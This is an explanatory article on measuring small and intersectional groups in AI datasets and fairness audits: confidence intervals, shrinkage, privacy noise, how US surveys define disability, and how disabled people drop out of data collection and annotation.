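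The same formula is common in model evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for language models and found that supposed 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model is right about all ten members of a group, the textbook interval is 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

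Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they suggest adding two members and two non-members to the count, then using the textbook formula. This simpler method gives results very similar to Wilson's. For 20 people in 2,000, it gives an interval of 0.64% to 1.55%.

### When the count is zero

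If a group's true share is p, the chance that a random sample of n people contains none of its members is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Finding no deaf people in a random sample of 1,000 is therefore compatible with a share of about 0.3%, or 3,000 deaf people in a collection of a million.

The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the population. *Missing data as data* points out that a zero count is stronger evidence of absence when the sample includes nearly everyone, provided people answered truthfully.

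The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects in particular age and gender groups. For a subgroup, n is the number of people in that subgroup. If 60 of the 1,000 people are over 70 and none of them is deaf, the upper limit on the deaf share of people over 70 is 5%, not 0.3%.

### Several pictures of one person

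All these formulas treat each item as a separate random draw. But ten photographs of one wheelchair user amount to only one draw, because the last nine add no information about how common wheelchair users are.

Suppose a sample of 2,000 photographs shows 200 people, ten times each, and two of those people are wheelchair users, who appear in 20 of the photographs. Treating the photographs as separate draws gives the interval above, 0.65% to 1.54%. But the sample contains only 2 wheelchair users among 200 people, so the interval should be 0.3% to 3.6%.

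When the question is how well a model works, repeated photographs do add something, because the model may succeed on one picture of a person and fail on another. Survey statisticians measure how much precision the repetition costs with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of photographs per person and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two photographs of the same person. With 20 people, ten photographs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 200 photographs then estimate the model's success rate about as precisely as 36 photographs of different people would. If the model either succeeds on all of a person's photographs or fails on all of them, the equivalent number is 20.

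A standard method adjusts an interval for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples even the adjusted interval contained the true value less often than it should.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict whether a student will get the next exercise right. One test set had 2,412 predictions about only 327 disabled students. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of students, keeping each student's predictions together. They found no significant difference in how well the models worked for students with and without disabilities, but they could have missed a small difference with so few disabled students.

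### How combinations thin out a group

An *intersectional cell* is a group defined by two or more attributes, such as older deaf women. Suppose an analyst sorts the 20 deaf people by age, gender and ancestry into 50 cells, the number Sony used when it planned FHIBE. Each cell would hold 0.4 people on average. If each person is equally likely to fall into any cell, the chance that a given cell stays empty is (49/50)²⁰, or about 67%.

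| Deaf people in the cell (illustrative) | Expected number of cells |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| One | 14 |
| Two or more | 3 |

An empty cell should therefore be expected, and it is not evidence that recruiters overlooked the people who belong in it. The dataset would need 1,500 deaf people to average 30 per cell. At a prevalence of 1%, that means recruiting 150,000 people, and some cells would still have fewer than 30 because groups differ in size.

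Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ cells, so ten attributes produce 1,024, and a dataset of 2,000 people has fewer than two people per cell on average.

### Groups that single attributes hide

Checking one attribute at a time avoids this shortage of people but can miss serious problems. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, but a classifier accepts only Black men and White women.

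| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every Black woman even though an auditor finds no difference when comparing men with women, and then Black people with White people. The composition of a dataset can hide a gap in the same way. For example, the COMPAS criminal justice records include almost no widowed Hispanic people.

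Kearns and colleagues propose testing a large family of combinations at once. They call a classifier fair if every group in the family satisfies

α × β ≤ γ

where α is the group's share of the population, β is the difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. Checking every combination can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. In practice, the researchers used ordinary learning algorithms to search for the group with the largest violation, on a dataset with 18 protected attributes.

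Because the formula multiplies the difference by the group's size, it allows more unfairness towards small groups. Suppose γ is 1% and the classifier accepts half of all people but no older deaf women, who are 1% of the population. The product is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, so the classifier passes. It would fail if the difference were six percentage points for a group that is 20% of the population. For any group whose share of the population is below γ, the classifier always passes.

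Kearns and colleagues defend this allowance as statistically necessary, since nobody can reliably estimate an acceptance rate from a few people. They also rule out testing every conceivable group, because the people a classifier misclassifies are also a group, so any imperfect classifier would fail the test. Both points are sound, but a classifier that passes has been shown to be fair only to groups above a certain size.

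According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, a 2019 study found that common methods for making models fairer often equalised results between groups defined by a single attribute but left large differences between groups defined by combinations of attributes. However, some of the differences that audits find between small groups are due to chance.

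### The worst-off cell changes from run to run

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how large that part can be. The study used US census survey data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment. For each task, it split the data into training and test sets in 28 ways, and it ran every audit five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

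Combining nine racial categories with two sexes gave 18 cells. Tomar excluded any cell with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which left 12.2 cells on average. At least one cell was too small in 91% of cases. The lowest accuracy found in such an audit therefore covers only the larger cells, and accuracy could be even lower for the excluded people.

Even among the remaining cells, the one with the lowest accuracy changed in 58.4% of comparisons when Tomar reran the audit of an unadjusted model with complete labels. The reruns also drew a new sample of people, so the changes reflect sampling variation as well as randomness in the software. The rate is still lower than the 11 in 12 expected by chance if there were 12 cells of equal size and the model worked equally well for all of them.

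The study also tested methods for making the models fairer. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or sex, it widened a gap between combinations of groups or lowered the accuracy of the worst-off cell. Comparing two runs of the same unadjusted model gave the same pattern in 55.0% of cases, so the 69.9% figure is not strong evidence of hidden harm on its own. One method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, accounted for almost all of the difference between the two rates. Without it, the rate was 46.9%.

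### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

Suppose a model is right about 80% of the people in each of 12 cells, and a test includes 25 people from each. By chance alone, the lowest cell score will be about 66% on average and the highest about 92%. An auditor would report a gap of about 26 percentage points between groups for which the model works equally well. With 400 people per cell, the lowest score would average about 77%.

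An auditor who chooses a cell because its score is low tends to overstate how badly it does, since a low score is partly bad luck. A simple remedy is to split the test data in two, using one half to find the worst-off cell and the other to measure it. This leaves fewer people for each step, so it helps least where cells are smallest.

Gap measures that cannot fall below zero have a similar upward bias. Dang and colleagues estimated one gap at 0.004, which was below its own interval of 0.005 to 0.016. Resampling adds random differences between the groups, which can only increase a gap near zero. The researchers therefore judged each gap by shuffling the group labels among the students 200 times and checking how often a gap at least as large appeared by chance.

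### Merging, dropping, recruiting and borrowing

An analyst has four main options when a cell is too small. Suppose a company tests a model that gives correct results for 90% of people overall and for 72 of 80 older deaf men, but for only 12 of 20 older deaf women.

| What the company does (illustrative) | Accuracy it reports for the women |
|---|---|
| Reports the cell as it is | 60%, with an interval of 39% to 78% |
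| Merges the women with the men | 84%, for all 100 older deaf people |
| Drops the cell | None |
| Recruits 180 more women, and the model is still right about 60% | 60%, with an interval of 53% to 67% |
| Combines the result with the general rate, which it gives the weight of 50 people | 81% |

Merging small groups gives a more precise estimate, but only for the combined group. This is reasonable if the people in the combined group have similar results, and Bogen notes that it can draw some attention to groups that would otherwise be left out. In this case, merging hides most of the problem. A merged category called "other" is harder to defend, because its members may have nothing in common except that they belong to small groups.

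Some rules let auditors drop small cells, which hides the problem completely. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to report results for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Tomar explains that the city's implementing rules, though not the law itself, let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. In data on a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 19,000 people. An auditor who drops a cell should at least state its size.

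Researchers routinely drop or merge small groups. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined papers that used the COMPAS records, which list six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that gave enough detail, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six. In 53 papers only two groups remained, most often African-American and Caucasian. Only the paper that kept all six treated Asian or Native American people as a separate group.

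Simson and colleagues suspect that convenience explains much of this, because many methods are easier to apply and compare with two groups. Only three of the 36 datasets in their wider review recorded disability or health conditions, and no experiment they reviewed used that information to define groups.

How researchers merge people into groups can also change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues found nine papers that used data from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing and that between them prepared the data in seven ways, including three ways of splitting age into two groups. The researchers ranked 13 models under each preparation. The rankings by predictive performance were similar across preparations (average correlation 0.75), but the rankings by fairness were almost unrelated (0.04), so the fairest model under one preparation could be among the least fair under another.

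Over-sampling is the only option that adds information about the small group. Recruiting deaf people through a deaf association would be much cheaper than contacting people at random, but its members may differ from other deaf people, for example by being more likely to use sign language.

### What a borrowed estimate contains

The last option in the table is a form of *shrinkage*, also called borrowing strength, which pulls the result for a small cell towards a typical value. In a *hierarchical model*, both the typical value and its weight come from the other cells. The more those cells differ from one another, the less weight their average gets.

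For a cell with x members of a group among n people, a simple version is

(x + C × m) / (n + C)

where m is the typical share and C is its weight, expressed as a number of people. Suppose a dataset has five contributors over 60 from Oceania, none of whom uses a wheelchair. In the other cells, 1 person in 50 does. If that typical share has the weight of 50 people, the estimate for the cell is (0 + 1) / (5 + 50), or 1 in 55, which is about 1.8%.

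This estimate is almost the same as the analyst's starting figure of 2%, because the five people supply only 5/55 of the weight. On their own, the five people are compatible with any share up to about 45%. The rule of three would give 60%, but it is accurate only for samples of more than about 30. The estimate depends far more on the assumptions than on the data. If the typical share had the weight of five people, the estimate would be 1%. If the analyst instead treated all shares as equally likely, a common Bayesian starting point, it would be 1 in 7, or 14%.

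Shrinkage usually reduces the average error over many cells, which makes it useful for a table of 50. It is least reliable for an unusual cell. If the dataset's upload page had kept out every older wheelchair user from Oceania, the model would still estimate 1.8%, because wheelchair users appear in the other cells. With 500 contributors in the cell and no wheelchair users, the estimate would fall to 0.18%. An analyst who publishes a shrunken estimate should therefore print the raw count beside it.

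### Withholding small counts

Very small counts can identify people, so organisations often withhold any figure below a chosen minimum, a practice called *suppression*. Bogen describes a tool at Meta that estimates results by race and returns nothing for a subgroup with too few people, such as two people in a population of 50.

Airbnb uses a stricter rule, which requires each set of matching records to reach a minimum size and contain several different values of the sensitive attribute. If everyone in a set had the same value, anyone who knew that a person was in the set would learn that person's value.

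Suppression fails if readers can recover the missing number by subtraction. If a table shows 120 contributors from a town, 118 of whom have no disability, readers can work out that two are disabled even if the table omits that number. The publisher therefore has to withhold another figure as well.

Withholding small counts may leave little to publish about combinations of groups. If the minimum publishable count is ten, a table that divides the 20 deaf people among 50 cells would almost certainly have no publishable count above zero. If the publisher also withholds zeros, readers cannot tell a cell with nine deaf people from a cell with none. It is better to publish the total of 20 and a few broad divisions, such as deaf people under and over 60.

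### Adding noise to every count

*Differential privacy* protects people by adding random noise to published results. It guarantees that including or removing any one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy and more noise. For a table of counts in which each person appears once, a standard method adds noise that is within about ±3/ε in 95% of cases.

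The amount of noise is the same for every count, so its relative effect is far greater for small groups.

| True count (illustrative) | Error at ε = 1 (±3 people) | Error at ε = 0.1 (±30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | ±0.015% | ±0.15% |
| 1,000 | ±0.3% | ±3% |
| 20 | ±15% | ±150% |

At ε = 0.1, a group of 20 people could easily be reported as 45 or as a negative number. The noise also distorts comparisons between groups, so it can hide a real disadvantage for a small group or create a false one. Bogen adds that small groups may need more noise than large ones to be equally safe from identification.

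Splitting a group into cells makes this worse. If a publisher adds noise at ε = 1 to each of the 50 cells, their sum is typically within about ±20 of the true number of deaf people, which is only 20. Replacing negative counts with zero also biases the total upward, because most of the cells are empty and noise can then only raise them. The expected total would be about 39 people instead of 20. A separate noisy count of all deaf people would be accurate to about ±3, but publishing it as well would weaken the privacy guarantee.

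The figures above assume that a trusted organisation holds the true answers and adds noise only to the totals. In the *local* version, each person's device randomises the answer before sending it. At ε = 1, a device could send the true yes-or-no answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. An analyst can correct the total for these known error rates, but for 2,000 people the corrected total would be accurate only to about ±84. That margin would be adequate for a group of 1,000 but would make a count of 20 deaf people useless.

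Organisations sometimes merge groups so that the combined counts are large enough to measure despite the noise. Bogen reports that Meta did this in a system meant to reduce racial disparities in who sees advertisements. To keep its privacy guarantee, Meta combined Native American and Alaska Native people, Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, and multiracial people into one category. The system therefore could not detect a disparity that affected only Native Americans.

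## What counts as a disability

The definition of disability can change the share of people counted as disabled almost fourfold. When the US Census Bureau tested new questions in 2022, the share was 8.1%, 13.9% or 31.7%, depending on the questions and the cut-off (Steinweg, Young and colleagues, *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report*, 2023). Dataset makers who report that 10% of their contributors are disabled therefore need to say how they asked.

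### Five definitions and four hard cases

"Disability" can mean any of these:

- *Diagnosis*: a clinician has identified a condition, such as epilepsy.
- *Functional difficulty*: the person has trouble with a basic activity, such as hearing or walking.
- *Limitation from surroundings*: a barrier, such as a building without a ramp, keeps someone with an impairment from taking part.
- *Legal status*: the person meets the definition in a particular law.
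- *Identity*: the person considers themselves disabled.

Diagnosis is part of the *medical model*, which treats disability as a problem in the individual. The *social model* places the problem in the person's surroundings, such as a building without a ramp. The World Health Organization (WHO) classification considers both functioning and surroundings. The Washington Group's *Disability in the United States* (2025) explains that, in this classification, disability arises from the interaction between a person and their circumstances.

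Legal definitions of disability vary with the purpose of the law. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, people with a history of one, and people whom others treat as having one. Social Security pays disability benefits only to people who cannot do substantial paid work because of a condition that will last at least a year or end in death. An accountant who uses a wheelchair and works full time meets the ADA's definition but not Social Security's.

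| Person (illustrative) | Diagnosis | Functional difficulty | Limitation from surroundings | ADA protection | Identifies as disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf woman who signs and sees deafness as a matter of language and culture | Yes | Yes | None among signers, serious at a clinic without an interpreter | Yes | No |
| Man with multiple sclerosis who is well on most days | Yes | During relapses | During relapses, if his employer is inflexible | Yes, if relapses limit him substantially | Sometimes |
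| Man whose hearing aid removes his difficulty | Yes | None with the aid | Little while the aid works | Yes, if he hears very poorly without it | No |
| Autistic woman who has never seen a specialist | No | Perhaps none that standard questions name | Yes, in a noisy office | Possibly, but hard to prove | Yes |

A count of diagnoses leaves out an autistic woman who has never been formally diagnosed. Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor (2024), in *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data*, point out that the Autistic Self Advocacy Network regards self-diagnosed people as equally part of its community. Counting only people who identify as disabled would miss a deaf signer who does not, although a voice-controlled product with no alternative to speech would be useless to her.

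### The standard questions

Official US figures mostly come from two sets of six questions about functional difficulty. The Census Bureau has used one set since 2008 in the American Community Survey (ACS), which goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year. Sony used the same six headings for FHIBE. The other set is the Short Set of the Washington Group, which the United Nations Statistical Commission set up to make disability figures comparable between countries. More than 90 countries have used the Short Set.

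| Topic | American Community Survey | Washington Group Short Set |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Deaf, or "serious difficulty hearing" | "difficulty hearing, even if using a hearing aid" |
| Seeing | Blind, or "serious difficulty seeing even when wearing glasses" | "difficulty seeing, even if wearing glasses" |
| Thinking | "serious difficulty concentrating, remembering, or making decisions" because of a condition | "difficulty remembering or concentrating" |
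| Walking | "serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs" | "difficulty walking or climbing steps" |
| Self-care | "difficulty dressing or bathing" | "difficulty with self-care, such as washing all over or dressing" |
| Errands | "difficulty doing errands alone" because of a condition | No question |
| Communication | No question | "difficulty communicating" in one's usual language |
| Possible answers | Yes or no | No difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, cannot do at all |
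| Who counts as disabled | Anyone with at least one "yes" | Anyone with at least one "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all" |

Both question sets count the deaf signer. The Short Set would probably miss the man with multiple sclerosis. It does not ask how long a difficulty lasts, and people usually answer for their typical state, according to *Time Reference of a Difficulty*, guidance from the UN regional commission ESCWA. The Short Set also leaves out the man with the hearing aid. The Washington Group allows for aids only in its seeing and hearing questions, where glasses and hearing aids often solve the problem. The ACS hearing question does not mention aids, so two people with the same hearing and the same device may answer differently. The autistic woman may say no to the ACS question on thinking because nobody has told her she has a condition.

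Scott Landes, a sociologist at Syracuse University, told The Nation's Health that the ACS questions omit intellectual, developmental, mental health and communication disabilities, as well as some related to physical health. The questions on thinking and errands will include some people with these disabilities, but the answers do not show which disability they have. The Short Set adds a question about communication but has none about mental health, pain or fatigue.

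A single question about identity can include all these conditions. In September 2025, the polling company Verasight asked US adults, "Do you identify as having any type of disability?" Verasight's *Few Americans identify as disabled* reports that 20.9% said yes and 3.4% preferred not to answer. But each respondent applies their own definition of disability.

### The Census Bureau's proposal

In October 2023, the Census Bureau proposed replacing its six questions with a version of the Short Set that kept the question about errands. The National Center for Health Statistics had recommended the change. Supporters argued that functioning is a matter of degree and that the new questions would allow comparisons with other countries. The Washington Group's *Most Commonly Asked Questions* also objects that yes-or-no answers force people to decide whether they "have" a difficulty.

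The bureau had already tested the questions on a national sample. It divided 120,000 addresses evenly among three versions of the survey, including one with the existing disability questions and one with the proposed set.

| Difficulty | Existing questions: "yes" | Proposed questions: "a lot" or "cannot do" | Proposed questions: "some" or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 4.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
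| Seeing | 2.6% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Thinking | 5.2% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| Walking | 7.4% | 4.3% | 16.0% |
| Self-care | 2.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Errands | 5.9% | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| Communication | Not asked | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Any of these | 13.9% | 8.1% | 31.7% |

The errands question had the same wording in both versions and differed only in the possible answers. Its figure still fell by about 40%, as did the overall figure, which suggests that the graded answers and the cut-off caused most of the drop. The figure for hearing fell by more than half, but the proposed hearing question also dropped the word "deaf" and told people to take hearing aids into account.

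"Some difficulty" is a very mixed category. In interviews before the test, the people who chose it ranged from those with outdated glasses to adults receiving disability benefits. Steinweg and colleagues also describe an earlier health survey that asked the same people both sets of questions. Of those in the "some difficulty" category, 37% answered yes to at least one of the ACS questions on the five shared topics, and the proposed cut-off would have stopped counting these people as disabled.

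The Census Bureau received more than 12,000 comments on its proposed survey changes, and most raised concerns about the disability questions. According to *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* (2024), commenters feared that the changes would lower estimates, affect funding and create a break in the data that would leave some local areas without comparable figures until 2030. Marlene Sallo, who heads the National Disability Rights Network and has a spine condition that causes difficulty on some days, told Fortune (2023) that the new questions might not count her as disabled. The disability rights group DREDF complained in its *Update on the Census Bureau's Counting of People with Disabilities* that disabled people had had little or no say in the changes.

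The Short Set is meant to find people with greater difficulty, so a lower figure is not in itself an error. Interviews also suggested that the people it identifies are more alike in how much difficulty they have. But many uses of the ACS, such as planning services, also concern people with milder or intermittent difficulties. The objections therefore apply more strongly to making the Short Set the main American measure than to using it for international comparisons.

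The bureau withdrew the proposal in February 2024 and later promised to keep the existing questions through 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024). Landes worried that the bureau could still return to the plan. The Federal Register notice for the 2027 survey, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), mentions no change to the disability questions.

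### US disability data in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a federal working group recommended in the National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Evidence Agenda on Disability* (2025) that agencies collect disability data whenever they collect other demographic data. By late 2026, the government was planning to collect less data in at least one major survey. The National Health Interview Survey, which uses the Short Set, could lose at least half its questions, according to Stobbe (2026), in *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey*. The plan is meant to save money, and the survey's response rates have also been falling.

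Some researchers and advocates told Stobbe that the shorter survey could wrongly classify up to a quarter of wheelchair users, and more than a third of blind or deaf people, as not disabled. Officials expected milder cuts than earlier proposals had suggested. If the cuts do lower the official disability rate, a dataset could seem to represent disabled people better even if its number of disabled contributors stayed the same.

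Advocates also want the ACS changed, but differently from the 2023 proposal. The National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026) calls on the Census Bureau to revise the questions together with disabled people before the 2030 census and to collect more data on rural areas and small groups.

### Why official figures differ

| Source | People covered | What the figure measures | Share disabled |
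|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey, 2024 | US, all ages | Any "yes" to six questions | 13.7% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 2022 | US adults | Any "yes" to six similar questions | 28.7% |
| National Health Interview Survey, 2024 | US adults, adjusted for age | Short Set, "a lot" or "cannot do" | 8.3% |
| WHO | World, all ages | Significant disability, estimated from data on health conditions | About 16% |

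The Census Bureau's *Anniversary of Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026) gives the ACS figure of 45.8 million people, and Disabled World reports the CDC figure of about 70 million adults. The three US figures leave out people in institutions such as nursing homes.

The gap between 13.7% and 28.7% is surprising because the questions are so similar. Leaving out children does not explain it, since the ACS counted 44.68 million disabled people of all ages in 2023. Even if all of them had been adults, they would have been only about 17% of the roughly 260 million adults living outside institutions.

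Differences in how the surveys collect answers may explain more of the gap. One person can answer the ACS for a whole household and may not know about a relative's difficulties, whereas the CDC telephones adults and asks them about themselves. The ACS is also legally required, so it may reach people who would ignore a voluntary health survey. A third survey with the same disability measure can also give higher estimates than the ACS, and the Census Bureau's *2025 SIPP* says it is hard to determine why disability rates in the third survey have risen.

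The 8.3% figure is low mainly because of the Short Set's cut-off. The age adjustment lowers it further because it weights each age group by its share of the world's adult population, which is younger than America's.

### Is 10% too few or too many?

Suppose a speech dataset has 1,000 contributors whose ages match those of the US population, and 100 of them count as disabled. The table compares that number with the results of the Census Bureau's 2022 test.

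| Questions the contributors answered (illustrative) | Disabled people expected | The dataset's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ACS questions, any "yes" | 139 | 28% too few |
| Proposed questions, "a lot" or "cannot do" | 81 | 23% too many |
| Proposed questions, "some" or more | 317 | 68% too few |

Each comparison is fair only if the contributors and the national sample answered the same questions. A company that used the ACS questions but compared its 10% with the 8.1% would report a surplus of disabled contributors when it had too few.

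The expected share also depends on age:

expected share = sum over age groups of (share of contributors in the group × disability rate in the group)

The next table applies this to two invented datasets of 1,000 adults, using the Washington Group's 2024 US rates.

| Age | US disability rate (Short Set) | Younger dataset (illustrative) | Older dataset (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 6.1% | 600 | 0 |
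| 30–39 | 5.2% | 300 | 0 |
| 40–49 | 5.4% | 100 | 0 |
| 50–59 | 9.0% | 0 | 200 |
| 60–69 | 12.2% | 0 | 300 |
| 70–79 | 17.1% | 0 | 300 |
| 80 and over | 32.6% | 0 | 200 |
| Disabled people expected | | 58 | 171 |

With 100 disabled contributors each, the younger dataset has 1.7 times the number expected for its contributors' ages, and the older one has less than 60% of its expected number. But adjusting for age can also hide a serious gap. The younger dataset exceeds its expected number even though it includes nobody over 50, and so none of the older disabled people who might use the product. Its makers should publish the comparison with and without the adjustment.

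### What one yes-or-no field hides

A dataset can contain enough disabled people and still lack those whose disability affects how well the model works for them. Suppose 95 of the 100 disabled contributors have difficulty walking or seeing, and a speech recogniser gets 95% of their sentences right, the same as for non-disabled people. The other five have slurred speech from cerebral palsy, and the recogniser gets 40% of their sentences right. The average for disabled contributors is about 92%, so a test that records only whether contributors are disabled shows a gap of about three percentage points, although the gap for those with slurred speech is 55 points.

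Which differences matter depends on the system. Aboulafia and colleagues describe hiring tools that analyse applicants' eye movements or the rhythm of their speech. The first kind may penalise blind applicants, and the second may penalise applicants who stammer. Six separate fields would help with the first kind but not reliably with the second, because the ACS has no question about speech. Dementia, attention deficit disorder and depression would also all fall under "thinking".

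### The case for a short standard set

A short standard set of questions is still useful because it lets a company compare its contributors with a reference population. There are no national figures for a question the company invents itself. Questions about functioning also let people answer without having a diagnosis or calling themselves disabled, and they reveal less than a list of conditions would. More detailed questions take longer, may put people off answering, and split contributors into smaller groups, which makes estimates less precise and privacy harder to protect.

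Even a standard set of questions needs careful translation. The Washington Group's *WG-SS Enhanced Question Specifications* warns against translating "some" and "a lot" as "moderate" and "severe", because the usual cut-off would then miss many people at risk. If only one language version of a form translates "a lot of difficulty" as "severe difficulty", that version could count fewer people with disabilities than the others.

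The best compromise for most datasets is to ask one standard set of questions, word for word, and add a question about whatever the system depends on. For a speech recogniser, the added question could be whether strangers often have trouble understanding the person. The makers can then compare the standard answers with national figures and use the extra answers to test the model. If they also want to know who identifies as disabled, they should ask that separately and not add those answers to the standard count.

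## How people with disabilities go missing from datasets and from the counts

Even a well-worded question about disability counts only the people who took part and whose data were kept. Disabled people can drop out at every stage of making a dataset, often without any record of it.

### Recruitment and tasks

Sony's recruitment rules for FHIBE, such as the English test and the ban on helping people upload pictures, are documented barriers at the first stage. Nobody can tell from the finished collection how many disabled people these rules kept out.

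For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who build or test AI products at one large technology company. The interviewees described recruiting for user studies, but the same obstacles could affect data collection. One manager's team aimed for 10% of participants to be disabled, or two people in a study of 20. If one in ten disabled recruits were deaf, about 81% of such studies would include no deaf people.

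One team needed people with limb differences because an image generator was drawing them badly, but the company's standard screening form had only three questions and was too general. Another team wanted to study colleagues who use assistive technology, but the approval process, meant to protect participants, took so long that the team moved on before it finished.

Data collected from a product's users also leaves out people who cannot use the product. A data scientist told Moharana and colleagues that people with speech disabilities probably could not use one of their company's voice products, and so could not use it to report the problem either. If the company trained a model on recordings from that product, the training data would lack these people's speech.

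Disabled people may drop out of datasets because they cannot do a task as specified, but this explanation rests on reasoning rather than a documented case. Meta's Casual Conversations v2, for example, asked people to talk for about a minute and read a passage aloud. A deaf person who only signs could not do either, and a blind person would need the passage in a format they could read. Meta may have made adjustments for them.

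### Recordings and photographs that look like errors

A data scientist in the same interviews found that some recordings in a speech dataset were unintelligible. A colleague said these most likely included people with speech disabilities. The data scientist could not confirm this and had no plan for handling such recordings, and so left them out of the analysis.

A quality filter can remove most of the recordings from people with disabilities while barely shrinking the dataset. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recordings come from people with speech disabilities, and the filter removes 60 of those and 1% of the rest. It removes only 1.6% of the data, but the share from people with speech disabilities falls from 1% to 0.4%. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) warns that developers often treat unusual data as noise and disregard it.

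Filters for blurred photographs probably have a similar effect on pictures taken by blind people, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind and low-vision people took and asked questions about. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that crowdworkers and in-house experts disagreed more than 40% of the time about whether a photograph had a privacy or quality problem. This makes "poor quality" an unreliable label for these pictures, but it does not show that a filter rejected them.

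A dataset can also include a person's recording but omit signs of their disability. Transcripts for speech recognition typically leave out repeated sounds and words. Developers often also trim stretches without speech, which can include a *block*, when someone who stutters is trying to speak but no sound comes out.

### Labelling stuttered speech

The largest English collection of stuttered speech, Sep-28k, has more than 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts. Three annotators, who were not clinicians and apparently did not stutter, marked each clip for five kinds of event. Two researchers who stutter, Sridhar and Wu, later relabeled 2,621 of the clips, changing more than a quarter of the labels. Tang and colleagues compared the two sets of labels.

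| Event | Agreement among the original annotators | Clips marked only in the original | Clips marked only in the new version | Difference in the total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged sound | 0.11 | 288 | 35 | 253 |
| Block | 0.25 | 251 | 67 | 184 |
| Repeated sound | 0.40 | 119 | 110 | 9 |
| Repeated word | 0.62 | 88 | 55 | 33 |
| Interjection, such as "um" | 0.57 | 193 | 85 | 108 |

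The totals for repeated sounds differ by only nine, although the two versions disagree about 229 clips. For prolonged sounds, most of the disagreements are over clips that only the original version marked, so the original total is far higher. The original annotators often marked ordinary hesitation as stuttering, for example when a speaker drew out an "um" while thinking.

Sridhar prioritized clips on which all three original annotators had agreed, so even unanimous labels could be wrong. The new labels are also one team's judgement, and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 comparison.

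Tang and colleagues then wrote new annotation rules with people who stutter. They first interviewed two AI professionals who stutter, one of whom had worked on the new Sep-28k labels. Both joined workshops to test and revise a draft. Two speech therapists, one of whom stutters, tested the next version. Finally, four people who stutter reviewed labels of their own speech.

In one recording, the speaker seemed to draw out the "h" in "how", but one of the AI professionals at the workshops recognised it from personal experience as a block. He compared a prolonged sound to slowly pushing open a heavy door, and a block to bumping repeatedly into a jammed one.

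Under the rules, annotators still use the five kinds of event but mark them in the transcript, so a developer can produce either a word-for-word version or one without the stutter. The rules also include a reminder to listen outside the segments that software has marked as speech. Wu proposed replacing majority votes with a chain of reviewers, each checking the previous one's work, and both therapists supported the idea.

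Disagreements remained even among people who stutter. Two of the four speakers found events in their own speech that the annotators had missed. Another agreed that one passage sounded like repetition but said she knew it as a block. The study did not measure whether the new rules improve agreement or make speech recognition more accurate.

Some annotation schemes, such as the one used in the LAION-400M audit, leave out disability. A safety analyst told Moharana and colleagues that the company's tests covered gender, race and religion but "never focused on disability". Another analyst asked a team building software to detect people in images whether they had tested it on people with disabilities or bodily differences. The team had checked gender, skin tone and age, and seemed confused by the question.

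### What 190 datasets record

The last stage at which disabled people can go missing from what outsiders can see is when a dataset's makers decide what to release. Sony, for example, published FHIBE's disability answers only as totals. Other teams never share their datasets at all.

*Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 190 datasets from 1984 to 2021 that researchers collected from disabled people and older adults. Anyone could download about 84 of them, and another 41 were available on request. The researchers who made the other 65, about a third of the total, gave no sign that they intended to share them.

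The researchers looked for demographic information in papers, web pages and the data files.

| Information about contributors | Datasets that report it | Share of the 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 | 54.2% |
| Age | 89 | 46.8% |
| Education | 23 | 12.1% |
| Race or ethnicity | 9 | 4.7% |
| None of these | 71 | 37.4% |

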